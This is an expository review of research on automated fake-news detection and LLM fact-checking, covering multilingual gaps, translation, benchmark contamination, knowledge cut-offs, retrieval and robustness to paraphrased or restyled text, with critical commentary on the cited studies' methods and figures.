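The ranking fits the idea that more pretraining text and larger models give a more even shared space. For example, mBERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and XLM-R on a much larger collection of web pages. The size of the gaps is less certain, because Gouliev and colleagues define the groups inconsistently and put Hungarian in both.

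The true statements are a bigger problem. Fact-checkers had identified the false ones, but Gouliev and colleagues generated most of the true ones with OpenAI's models, as corrections of the false claims. In five of the six sample pairs they print, the true statement contains a denial, such as the Spanish for "no such ban exists". A detector could do well in every language by recognising denials or machine-written prose. Genuine news seldom takes the form of a correction, so the scores probably overstate how well these models would classify it.

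### Translating the input

Every type of detector, including word-count classifiers, can process foreign text once it is translated. *Cross-lingual COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (2021), for instance, trained detectors on English COVID-19 news and applied them to machine translations of Chinese articles.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested two small language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Each model received 190 claims per language, each with the relevant fact-checking article, from which another model had removed sentences that gave away the verdict. Shah also had GPT-4o mini translate the Greek and Romanian claims into English.

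| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translation raised Llama's score by 40 points for Greek and 33 for Romanian. Qwen had less room to improve because it scored higher in the original languages. But Shah counted only the answer "refuted" as correct, so a program that always gave this answer would score 100%. The table shows how often each model answered "refuted", which is little evidence of whether it could tell false claims from true ones.

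Shah attributes the remaining gap between translated and English claims partly to context lost in translation. But the languages had different sets of claims, so the Greek and Romanian claims may have been harder.

Other tests found much smaller effects. *SWARM* (2026) covers Russian propaganda in search results in nine languages, including Hindi, Polish and Spanish. Switching between the original text and an English translation changed F1 by at most 0.02. Translation helped open language models slightly but did not help closed models or fine-tuned encoders. Fluent speakers rated 86% of a sample of 78 translations as adequate and found only minor losses in the rest.

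These results suggest that translation helps mainly when the model is weak in the original language. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in 20 languages and found the same pattern, with translation into English improving results for the low-resource languages. An operator with a strong multilingual model could therefore skip translation for Spanish but should test whether it helps for a language such as Wolof, where the translation itself may also be poor.

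### Prompting a large language model

Prompting needs neither labels nor a translator, but accuracy varies greatly between languages. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) gave five models 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages and asked for "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o declined to judge 43% of the claims but has a reported accuracy of 73%, so the accuracy figures must cover only the claims that received a verdict. The last column combines the two published figures.

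| Model | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | No verdict | Correct verdicts, share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 43.0% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.4% | 16.6% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 10.4% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 25.6% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.4% | 36.7% | 34% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate but left the most work for people. GPT-3.5's error rate in Serbian was 49.9%, about as bad as guessing. Its error rate was 46% in Arabic, 41.9% in Polish, 17.1% in German and 12.5% in Dutch.

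Fact-checkers in different countries choose different kinds of claim, which could account for some of this variation. Saju and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusted for features such as the age and type of each claim. The odds of a correct verdict were still 0.43 times as high in Arabic as in English, 0.50 times in Italian and 0.58 times in Polish. Italian and Polish have plenty of text online, so a shortage of training text cannot fully explain the gaps. All five models tested are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have smaller gaps.

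African languages are a harder test. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 18,000 claims in English and ten African languages. The model reads a document and a claim and decides whether the document supports the claim, refutes it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%. Without examples, most of the open models averaged about 33% in the African languages, while Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters came close to 60%.

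One model's results suggest that a score of 33% may come from misusing the three labels rather than from failing to understand the language. AfriqueQwen-14B, a version of Qwen adapted to African languages, scored between 33% and 35% on the health claims in every language, including English. With three examples in the prompt, its average in the African languages rose from 34% to as much as 77%. Three examples cannot teach a model Hausa or Zulu, so they more likely showed it how to use the labels.

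Fine-tuning AfriqueQwen on 2,328 claims raised its average score on the health claims in African languages to 60% when the prompt also included the relevant sentences. The model scored 65.6% in Swahili, 65.2% in English, 46.9% in Wolof and 45.2% in Twi. Azime and colleagues had human translators put the same health claims and documents into every language, so the gap of about 20 points between Twi and English reflects the language rather than the subject. Translation errors might explain some of the gap, although the team checked the translations.

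### Datasets made by translating English ones

Translation can also produce training data. For *Arabic_Translated_LAIR_WELFAKE_dataset*, Albtoush (2026) translated WELFake's headlines and LIAR's statements into Arabic with Google Translate and a second translation model. Cleaning and merging left 74,559 items. *Impact of Transformers on Multilingual Fake News Detection for Tamil and Malayalam* describes a translated dataset used to test mBERT, XLM-R and MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages.

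Many English style cues are lost in this process. Arabic has no capital letters, so a headline in capitals looks like any other. Albtoush's cleaning also deleted digits, common reporting verbs and all characters outside the Arabic block, including Latin letters and the exclamation mark. Deleting the verbs probably removes the Arabic for "said", one of the strongest signs of real news in ISOT. Using headlines alone discards the "(Reuters)" tag that opens the real articles.

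Subject matter and vocabulary survive translation much better. Names such as Trump and Clinton have standard Arabic spellings, and alarming words usually have alarming equivalents. "Video", a strong sign of fake news in ISOT, also has an Arabic form. Verma's classifier did well on ISOT using only the English headlines, so a detector trained on the Arabic versions may score well too. But it would have learned which American stories unreliable American sites favoured, which would be of little help in judging a rumour about bread prices in Cairo.

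Translating a dataset also carries over any errors in its labels. Albtoush's description of the labels follows WELFake's public record, which probably has them reversed. If Albtoush converted the labels on that basis, the WELFake items are now labelled the opposite way to the LIAR items, and a detector trained on both would learn contradictory rules. Reading a few dozen headlines would show whether this happened.

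Mixing English articles with articles in local languages makes a score harder to interpret. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian-language datasets, lists a 2023 study by Raja and others that combined the English dataset ISOT with Dravidian_Fake, which has about 26,000 articles in Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam. The highest reported accuracy was 93.31%, with mBERT and XLM-R.

How well the 93.31% figure reflects accuracy on Dravidian news depends on how many of the test articles were English. If the test set contained both collections in proportion to their size, ISOT would supply 63% of it, and a detector that was 99% accurate on ISOT would need only about 83% accuracy on the Dravidian articles to average 93.31%. If the test set held only Dravidian articles, the figure would be an in-domain score, though it could still reflect the style of the sources. Separate scores for each language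 would show how accurate the detector was on the Dravidian articles.

Posts originally written in a language can be much harder to classify than text translated into it. *Unified Large Language Models for Misinformation Detection in Low-Resource Linguistic Settings* (2025) lists a study in which the best of three Arabic encoders classified hand-labelled Arabic social media posts with 72.6% accuracy. That figure is a better guide to accuracy on Arabic rumours than a high score on translated American headlines.

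### Language, local knowledge and missing fact-checks

A detector can fail on a false story in Yorùbá because it misreads the text, because it lacks the relevant facts about Nigeria, or because nobody has fact-checked the story, and each cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The verdict is right when the same item is in English | Translation, or a model with more training text in the language |
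| Local knowledge | The verdict is wrong in English too, though the model can judge similar claims about other countries | Documents about the country, supplied with the claim |
| No fact-check | There is no reliable label or evidence in any language | People who investigate and publish the answer |

In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of language separately from that of local knowledge. They asked eight language models the same 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each question was available in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. The table shows average accuracy in English and in Yorùbá, the language with the lowest scores.

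| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

In English, the models scored 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the United States. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered their scores by 24 points on the American questions but only 9 on the Nigerian ones, because they had answered few of those correctly in English. The change of language affected the strongest models much less than the others. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 answered nearly as many questions about Britain and America correctly in a Nigerian language as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 answered about a third as many. No model scored above 31% on the Nigerian questions in any language.

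Afolabi and colleagues also asked the Nigerian questions in the local languages but requested answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than two points, and they conclude that a model that fails in Yorùbá does not know the fact. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a model that misunderstood the Yorùbá question would fail whichever language it answered in. Accuracy rose nine points when the questions were asked in English, which shows that models sometimes did misunderstand them. Most failures were still due to missing knowledge, since about 80% of the answers were wrong even in English.

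The gap in knowledge depends on the kind of fact. On English questions about all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 97.7% of those about politics and 95.8% of those about culture, but only 26.0% of those about official statistics. A model like this could probably use its memory to reject a false claim about who governs Chad, but not a false child mortality rate. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the statistics are hard to learn because they are in tables in PDF reports, whereas most training text is prose. They tested knowledge of facts, but a detector must also judge rumours that no official table covers.

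Giving a program documents does not remove the language problem, because the program must first find the relevant passage. Azime and colleagues tested how well search models ranked the sentences relevant to a claim within a single document, using health data with the same texts in every language. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the model that did best on average in the African languages scored 0.41 there and 0.74 in English.

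A shortage of fact-checks limits both training and test data. Saju and colleagues put worldwide output at roughly 110,000 fact-checks a year, from more than 400 organisations, and note that their data favours languages with active fact-checkers. They also excluded languages with fewer than 100 claims, so their results do not measure how the models perform in languages without fact-checkers. Research also favours English. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* cites a review of 43 papers on detecting health misinformation, of which 72% studied only English and two covered several languages.

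A fact-check in one language can sometimes be used for claims in another. Vykopal and colleagues' models matched new claims with existing fact-checks, including those in other languages. This would help when a vaccine rumour spreads from English into Hausa, but if a rumour about a local clinic starts in Hausa, there may be no fact-check to match until a journalist investigates.

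## Memorised benchmarks, cut-off dates and retrieved evidence

The standard English datasets often have the reverse problem. Their fact-checks have been online for years, so a large language model's pretraining text probably includes many of them. The Qwen3 model that kept a steady median of 0.77 in the ten-dataset comparison dates from 2025, years after the newest texts in those datasets. PolitiFact, the source of LIAR's labels, publishes each claim and its verdict on the same page, so a model pretrained on that page may reproduce the verdict without assessing the claim. Researchers use the term benchmark contamination when pretraining text includes test items or discussion of them.

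### Remembered verdicts, hindsight and knowledge

Operators want a model to use some of what it remembers. In November 2025 a claim circulated that Barron Trump, the US president's son, had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that six language models could produce the facts that undermine it without searching. Barron Trump was born in March 2006, and senators must be at least 30. A model that combines these facts could also rebut a similar claim about any other 19-year-old, whereas recalling a "false" rating for this one sentence would not help it with the next claim.

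*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) shows that a model tested today on old claims can answer from what people learned later. Its example is Facebook's treatment of posts saying that COVID-19 had been made in a laboratory. Facebook removed these posts in April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, because the idea of a laboratory leak had begun to attract serious attention. Fact-checkers in April 2020 did not have this later knowledge, and neither will a detector judging new stories.

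### TripleFact

In *TripleFact*, Xu and Yan (2025) designed a three-test evaluation to resist contamination and ran it on 17 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

- Claims written by people (score H). One author wrote true and false stories in the style of PolitiFact's recent items, and the other checked them, leaving 100 of each. The false ones were meant to fool the models. One said that Russia had won the war in Ukraine in 2024.
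- Claims collected live (score R). Every six hours for a week, a program gathered posts on trending topics from the social network X, and GPT-4o mini turned them into 157 claims. The models judged each claim with the help of ten web pages from a Google search, and the correct labels followed several days later. R is the share of correct verdicts multiplied by the share of claims for which the model cited at least three pages.
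- Invented names (score B). GPT-4o mini replaced the names in test statements from LIAR2, an enlarged version of LIAR, and added a sentence describing each invented person or organisation. B is the accuracy on the altered statements minus the accuracy on the originals, so a negative value suggests reliance on the real names.

The final score is

(1 + B) × (H + R) / 2

OpenAI's o1-preview came first with a score of 0.788 (0.988 × 0.798), based on an H of 0.718, an R of 0.878 and a B of −0.012. The smallest Llama model came last with 0.258.

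Xu and Yan's best-known finding is that contamination inflates results by up to 23%. To measure this, they deliberately contaminated GPT-4o mini by fine-tuning it on material related to their own tests, in four versions and at several strengths. The figure therefore does not measure how contaminated LIAR or any other old benchmark is. The table gives the results at full strength.

| Fine-tuning material | H | R | B | Final score |
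|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| News on similar subjects | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Posts, web pages and papers connected with the test items | 0.47 | 0.56 | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| Test claims without labels (for LIAR2, labelled training claims) | 0.47 | 0.68 | −0.08 | 0.53 |
| Test claims with labels | 0.52 | 0.85 | −0.18 | 0.56 |

The 23% refers to a rise in R of 23 percentage points, from 0.62 to 0.85, when the model had trained on the test claims together with their answers. Training on the claims without the answers raised R by six points, and training on looser material lowered it. An old PolitiFact claim resembles the worst case because its verdict appears next to it on the page. But a model probably memorises a page it sees once among trillions of words less well than an item in a small fine-tuning set that it goes through three times.

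The final score moved much less than its parts, staying between 0.49 and 0.57 at every strength. Xu and Yan present this as proof of robustness, but they contaminated all three tests in equal proportion, so the fall in B offset much of the rise in H and R. A real model's pretraining data may include LIAR2 but cannot include this week's posts. Its negative B would then lower R even though memorisation had not inflated R.

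### How far TripleFact separates memory from knowledge

Replacing names stops a model from using relevant background knowledge as well as memorised benchmark items. One LIAR2 statement says that three doctors from the same hospital died suddenly after it mandated a fourth COVID-19 vaccine. In the altered version, three "healers" die after a fourth "Zeta-19" vaccine, and the added description says only that Zeta-19 is a vaccine against a viral infection. A model could not apply information about the safety record of COVID-19 vaccines here. A fall in accuracy could therefore come from the loss of either memorised items or background knowledge. The replacements also contained errors, and about 15% of GPT-4o mini's altered statements needed correction by hand.

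The live claims separate the two better because they were published after the models' training ended. But the models read ten web pages per claim, so R mostly measures how well they use evidence and is not comparable with a zero-shot score on an old dataset.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues think pretraining exposure probably had only a limited effect on their comparison. They point to the lower scores with examples from other datasets, but only Llama's scores fell consistently. Scores too low to come from memorised verdicts support their view better. Qwen3 reached only 0.60 on LIAR-PLUS, whose verdicts had been public for years. In Xu and Yan's own results, the 17 models were right on only 20% to 41% of the original LIAR2 statements. When DeVerna and colleagues asked for PolitiFact's exact grades, models without outside evidence did little better than guessing.

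Word-for-word recall of verdicts therefore seems to explain little of Qwen's median score. Hindsight could explain more, since Qwen did well on the COVID-19 posts (0.84) and the Notre-Dame fire (0.86), and both events were widely reported long before its training ended. But logistic regression also did well on both, so those texts may simply be easy to classify.

### Looking for memory directly

One common check for memorisation gives a model the start of a test item and measures whether it can complete the rest. A correct completion may only mean that the text was predictable. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), a study of this method's errors, cites the argument by Cooper and others that short sequences cannot be used to tell memorised text from predictable text. This problem is acute for fake news because headlines and LIAR's 18-token statements are short. Cooper and others' remedy is to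 run the same check on similar texts that the model cannot have seen.

Lu and Setiawan hid the names in 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checkers had judged, and asked models, without giving them any evidence, whether each was true. As a control they used GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all the claims were made.

| Model | Training text | True claims accepted, names shown | True claims accepted, names hidden |
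|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Includes 2020 | 42% | 13% |
| phi-4 | Includes 2020 | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-2-XL | Ends in 2017 | 39% | 69% |

Qwen's overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8% when names were hidden, because 68% of the claims are false and the model rejected more claims, both true and false. Accuracy alone would not have revealed its dependence on names. It classified the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as true with complete confidence when names were shown, and as false with complete confidence when they were hidden.

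Lu and Setiawan attribute most of this fall to memorised outcomes, since the control model, GPT-2-XL, did not show it. But GPT-2-XL is far weaker and had little knowledge to lose. Some of the altered claims also make little sense. For example, the software that found the names classed COVID-19 as a person, so one claim became a report of a new vaccine to fight an unnamed person. The test shows that Qwen relies on facts about named people and events, but those facts could have come from a fact-check or from ordinary news at the time.

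He and colleagues looked for remembered evidence instead of remembered verdicts. Each model wrote a fact-check of a claim from memory. A program then listed the pieces of evidence in that text and in the human fact-check, paired them one to one, and averaged the similarity over the human list. If the human fact-check has four pieces of evidence and their matches score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.65, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the claim counts as contaminated. The researchers set that threshold by comparing the program's decisions with human judgements on 180 claims, and the two agreed on 76% to 82% of them. The method also flags the Barron Trump claim, so their definition of contamination includes useful knowledge.

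### Knowledge cut-offs

A model's knowledge cut-off is the date at which its training text ends, which for GPT-5.2 is August 2025. Without a search, a model can judge a later event only by how plausible it sounds, and some real events sound implausible. On 3 January 2026 President Trump announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about the raid, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to Columbia Journalism Review. *Wired* described such errors as expected behaviour, given the cut-off.

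Testing on claims that appeared after a model's cut-off does not fully protect against contamination, because some of those claims are not new. He and colleagues collected 901 English claims that fact-checkers had examined between October and December 2025. One December claim said that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. This had happened in Scarborough in 2022, so all six models could supply the evidence. Depending on the model, between 17% and 29% of the claims counted as contaminated on all three similarity measures.

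The team then gave each model web search and scored its verdicts. The last column covers the 154 claims for which no model had memorised the evidence on any measure. All scores are macro-F1.

| Model | Share contaminated | Contaminated claims | Other claims | 154 claims new to all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1% | 57.7% | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.0% | 56.4% | 46.8% | 39.1% |
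| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.1% | 61.2% | 49.9% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 29.3% | 57.5% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

The gap between contaminated and other claims was largest for Gemini 3 Flash, at 11.3 points, and was not statistically significant for GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek. Gemini 3 Flash led on the contaminated claims and GPT-5.2 on the rest, so contamination can change which model looks best. But claims about old, well-documented facts are also easier to check by searching, so the gap may overstate the effect of memorisation.

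Even with web search, accuracy on the 154 new claims ranged from 49% to 64%. A program that always answered "refuted" would have reached 68%, but with a macro-F1 of only 27%. *VeriTaS* (2026), a multilingual benchmark updated every quarter, also found that scores on claims from before the cut-off substantially overestimate real-world ability.

### Checking a claim by retrieval

A detector that searches for evidence can in principle check claims about events after its training cut-off. An invented example of such a claim is the post "US troops have seized Maduro! Photo shows him under guard at an airfield."

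1. Extract the claims. The post makes two, that US forces captured Maduro and that the photo shows him afterwards, and each needs its own verdict.
2. Search. The program turns each claim into queries. DEFAME, the system that He and colleagues used, fetches the three most relevant pages per query, and the model decides whether to search again.
3. Judge the evidence. The model assesses whether each page supports or contradicts the claim. It should also consider who published the page, when, and whether several pages repeat a single source.
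4. Give a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence".

The verdicts on the capture and the photos should differ here, so a single label for the whole post would be wrong about one of them. According to EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, the White House had confirmed the capture but had released no pictures of Maduro in custody, and some of the circulating images carried the watermark of Google's AI tools.

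### What searching adds

DeVerna and colleagues compared models with and without search on about 6,100 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2024. Search raised macro-F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but lowered it for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, which almost never cited a page. 46% of GPT-4o's answers linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the verdict, so much of the gain reflects how well the model finds a published answer.

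The best model scored 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's articles. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three search results for 96% of the claims. The score therefore mainly reflects finding and copying a verdict, and is weak evidence that the model could grade a claim from the facts alone.

DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so. The team, which includes both TripleFact authors, criticises that earlier framework because its data cannot be released and its evidence has no time stages. For 737 news events from November 2025, after GPT-5.2's cut-off, the team gathered evidence available three days before the event, on the day, and three days after. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims, and people checked them.

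GPT-5.2's verdicts matched the final outcome (true, false or ambiguous) for 47.6% of claims with early evidence, 76.3% with evidence up to the day of the event and 77.3% with evidence up to three days after it. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. The newer evidence added nearly 30 points, almost all by the day of the event. The test did not measure live searching, because the researchers selected the evidence and kept only page titles, sources and dates.

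### Before anyone has published the answer

Search cannot help when the evidence does not exist yet. In LiveFact, people judged that 3,698 of the 4,392 claims (84%) could not be settled with the evidence available three days before the event. In the next table, "ambiguous" counts as correct wherever the evidence at that stage could not settle the claim.

| Model | Three days before | Day of the event | Three days after |
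|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2% | 36.4% | 33.9% |

Llama 3.3 gave firm verdicts on most claims that nobody could yet decide. GPT-5.2 was far more cautious, though a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have done better at the earliest stage. Qwen3-235B had the best average over all the tests but was worse than GPT-5.2 at withholding judgement, which matters most in the first hours of a story.

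Ordinary benchmarks hide this difficulty by supplying evidence that appeared after the claim. Lu and Setiawan tried to date every page of evidence in AVeriTeC and tested Qwen3-14B on the claims. It was right on 75.3% of them without evidence, 78.2% with evidence from before the claim, and 84.4% with all the evidence. They found no datable earlier evidence for 54% of the claims. The later pages raised accuracy by 9.0 percentage points on those claims and by 3.1 points on the rest.

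The 54% is probably too high, because the researchers excluded the many pages with no recoverable publication date. The gap also depends on the dataset. On QuanTemp++, a set of numerical claims, only about 4% of the evidence was later than the claim, and accuracy did not change. Date filters on live search engines are an unreliable remedy. Lu and Setiawan cite a 2026 study by El Lahib and others in which filtered searches still returned later pages.

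### Poor sources and false evidence

Citing sources does not guarantee a correct verdict. In TripleFact's live test, the smallest Llama model cited at least three pages for 62% of the claims but was right on only 40%. The GPT models in DeVerna and colleagues' study mostly cited outlets with high reliability ratings, but the outlets leaned left politically, which could weaken conservative readers' trust in the verdicts. Without the added summaries, more than a third of those models' answers cited no page.

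Fabricated evidence is harder to handle because a model may find nothing wrong with the text. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, gave seven models 4,800 false claims, each with invented supporting evidence, and asked for a credibility rating from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The ratings were on average 93.0% higher than for the claims alone. GPT-5's average rose from 1.94 to 3.91 on the hardest claims, and from 1.19 to 2.86 even on claims with obvious factual errors. In 29% of cases, the models switched from cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, to riskier advice.

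Wan and colleagues report that reasoning models were more susceptible to fabricated evidence, but the non-reasoning model GPT-3.5 was about as easy to persuade as the reasoning model Qwen-turbo, with ratings of 4.07 and 4.05 on the hardest claims. The experts they recruited judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, so people would make some of the same errors. A real search would usually return some genuine pages alongside the false ones, which might limit the damage, but early in a breaking story the false pages may be the only ones.

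The proposed defence adds a second model that infers the intent behind the evidence and warns the first model before it rates the claim. The warnings consistently reduced the rise in credibility ratings. Every claim in the benchmark is false, so the results cannot show whether the warnings would also lower the ratings of true claims supported by genuine evidence.

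## Reworded and machine-written false news

Most fake news detectors don't search for evidence, so their verdicts depend on how a story is written. Researchers test this by rewording articles and checking whether the verdicts change. They also have language models write false stories and check whether detectors catch them. A detector can pass the second test just by recognising machine-written text, even though such text can also be true.

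### How each family should react

Word-count classifiers should lose the most accuracy from rewording, because they ignore any synonym that never appeared in the training articles. But a paraphrase usually keeps the names and places, so much of the article's score stays the same.

The experiments contradict much of what one would expect from how these models are built and trained. A CNN should cope with synonyms better than a word-count classifier because similar words have similar embeddings, though a change of word order can stop a filter from responding. Encoders process the whole passage and can give two wordings of a sentence similar vectors, but fine-tuning trains them to use whatever separates the classes, which in many datasets is tone. A prompted language model has had no such training and has some knowledge of the world, so it should classify by content and be the least affected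 by rewording.

### Paraphrased posts about COVID-19

Raza and colleagues reworded a single headline, but Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, tested all three families of detector on about 10,500 posts. The posts came from the COVID-19 collection on which Sikosana had compared linear classifiers with CNNs. A GPT model, a Llama model and Pegasus, an older text generator, each paraphrased both the real and the fake posts. The table gives the accuracy of five of the 17 detectors.

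| Detector | Original | GPT paraphrase | Llama paraphrase | Pegasus paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 91.3% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 86.3% |
| Support vector machine, TF-IDF | 92.1% | 90.8% | 89.6% | 86.4% |
| CNN | 92.0% | 90.3% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 93.0% | 92.2% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 93.9% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 87.9% |

The detectors lost about one to three points on the GPT and Llama paraphrases and five to seven on the Pegasus paraphrases. Word-count classifiers were about as robust as BERT, probably because paraphrases of short factual posts keep most of the words that a linear classifier relies on.

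By an automatic measure of meaning similarity, Pegasus's paraphrases were the furthest from the originals. Paraphrasing, rather than the detectors, may therefore have caused some of the extra errors, since a post that has lost its false claim no longer fits its old label. Das and Dodge also do not make clear whether they retrained the detectors on the paraphrased posts. If they did, detectors trained only on the originals might perform even worse.

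Das and Dodge suspect that changes of tone cause some of the errors. In one example, Llama's paraphrase made a negative fake post slightly positive, and BERT then classified it as real. In nearly 7% of GPT's paraphrases, the balance of positive and negative sentiment moved by more than 0.5, where the largest possible change is 2. But the paper does not show that detectors made more errors on those posts than on the rest.

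On LIAR's six grades, accuracy was between 18% and 28% with every wording, and paraphrasing had no consistent effect. Accuracy on the original statements was already so low that paraphrasing could not reduce it much.

### The same story in another outlet's style

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite real test articles in the style of a tabloid and fake ones in the style of a mainstream news outlet. The detectors had trained on unaltered articles. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent before and after the rewriting. LUN is a collection of trusted articles, satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

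| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, text part only (CNN) | 80 → 71 | 71 → 68 | 79 → 66 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 85 → 72 | 75 → 69 | 81 → 56 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87 → 76 | 74 → 71 | 82 → 52 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 86 → 75 | 74 → 71 | 84 → 53 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 70 → 42 | 56 → 40 | 80 → 60 |
| Llama 2 13B, zero-shot | 63 → 33 | 54 → 26 | 71 → 33 |
| SheepDog | 88 → 81 | 76 → 74 | 93 → 86 |

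On PolitiFact and GossipCop, the prompted language models' scores fell more than those of the other detectors, although they should have been the steadiest. Half the articles in each dataset are fake, so a program that gave every article the same label would score 33%. Llama 2 scored 26% on GossipCop, so it was wrong more often than right. It apparently took a tabloid tone as a sign of falsehood and a sober tone as a sign of truth, although nobody had trained it on labelled news. Putting four labelled examples in GPT-3.5's prompt made almost no difference.

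Newer models may rely less on tone. Neither DeepSeek-V3.2 nor GPT-5.2 flagged a smaller share of Lai's hard-news rewrites of real entertainment stories than of the originals. Both would have done so if they treated sober prose as a sign of truth.

Encoders lost little on celebrity gossip but fell close to chance on LUN, where the CNN lost less than half as much as RoBERTa. Wu and colleagues suggest that pretrained encoders overfit to style more easily. They did not test a word-count classifier.

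The test is a deliberate worst case, because it gives true and false news each the style that readers expect of the other. How far scores fall also depends on the outlet imitated. RoBERTa scored 52% on LUN when GPT-3.5 imitated one tabloid and 68% when it imitated another.

### Training on several versions of each story

SheepDog, the detector that Wu and colleagues propose, learns from three versions of every training article: the original, a sober rewrite and a sensational one. It fine-tunes RoBERTa to minimise

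L = L_news + L_style + L_faults

where L_news is the error on the real-or-fake label and L_style measures how far the predictions for the two rewrites are from the prediction for the original. If the detector gives a fake article a 90% probability of being fake but its sober rewrite only 30%, L_style is large, and training pulls the two together. L_faults is the error in predicting which of four faults, such as a lack of credible sources, GPT-3.5 had found in the article. The operator needs GPT-3.5 only during training.

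Nearly all of the gain comes from the rewrites. Removing them lowers F1 on the restyled LUN articles from 86% to 53%, while removing the list of faults lowers it only to 85%.

GPT-3.5 generated both the training rewrites and the restyled test articles, so SheepDog might have learned GPT-3.5's style. A version trained on Llama 2's output instead scored 82% on LUN, which suggests that most of the gain does not depend on using the same model for both. The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, and SheepDog's lead over the best rival amounts to about three of these.

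### Machine-written and false are different things

*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) distinguished identifying who wrote a text from judging whether it is true. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, can help with the first task. It can also expose some human liars, because people tend to write differently when they deceive. A language model writes in the same style whether its statement is true or false, so its style does not reveal which statements are false.

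One test used Grover, a language model that writes news and comes with a detector for machine-written text. Grover extended CNN articles with answers to questions about them, and people labelled each answer true or false. After fine-tuning on such examples, the detector distinguished true answers from false ones with 71% accuracy. Detecting that a machine had written a sentence was much easier, even when a person had written the rest of the article.

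Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, showed what happens when training data mixes up the two questions. They trained ten encoders on human-written real and fake articles from GossipCop and PolitiFact, plus fakes written by ChatGPT, and then tested them on real articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The table gives accuracy on the GossipCop part for three of the encoders. The last column shows accuracy after the team added paraphrased real articles to the training data.

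| Encoder | Human-written real | Human-written fake | ChatGPT fake | Paraphrased real | Paraphrased real, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 81% | 78% | 100% | 24% | 91% |
| BERT, base | 87% | 67% | 99% | 46% | 93% |
| DeBERTa, base | 93% | 57% | 98% | 41% | 95% |

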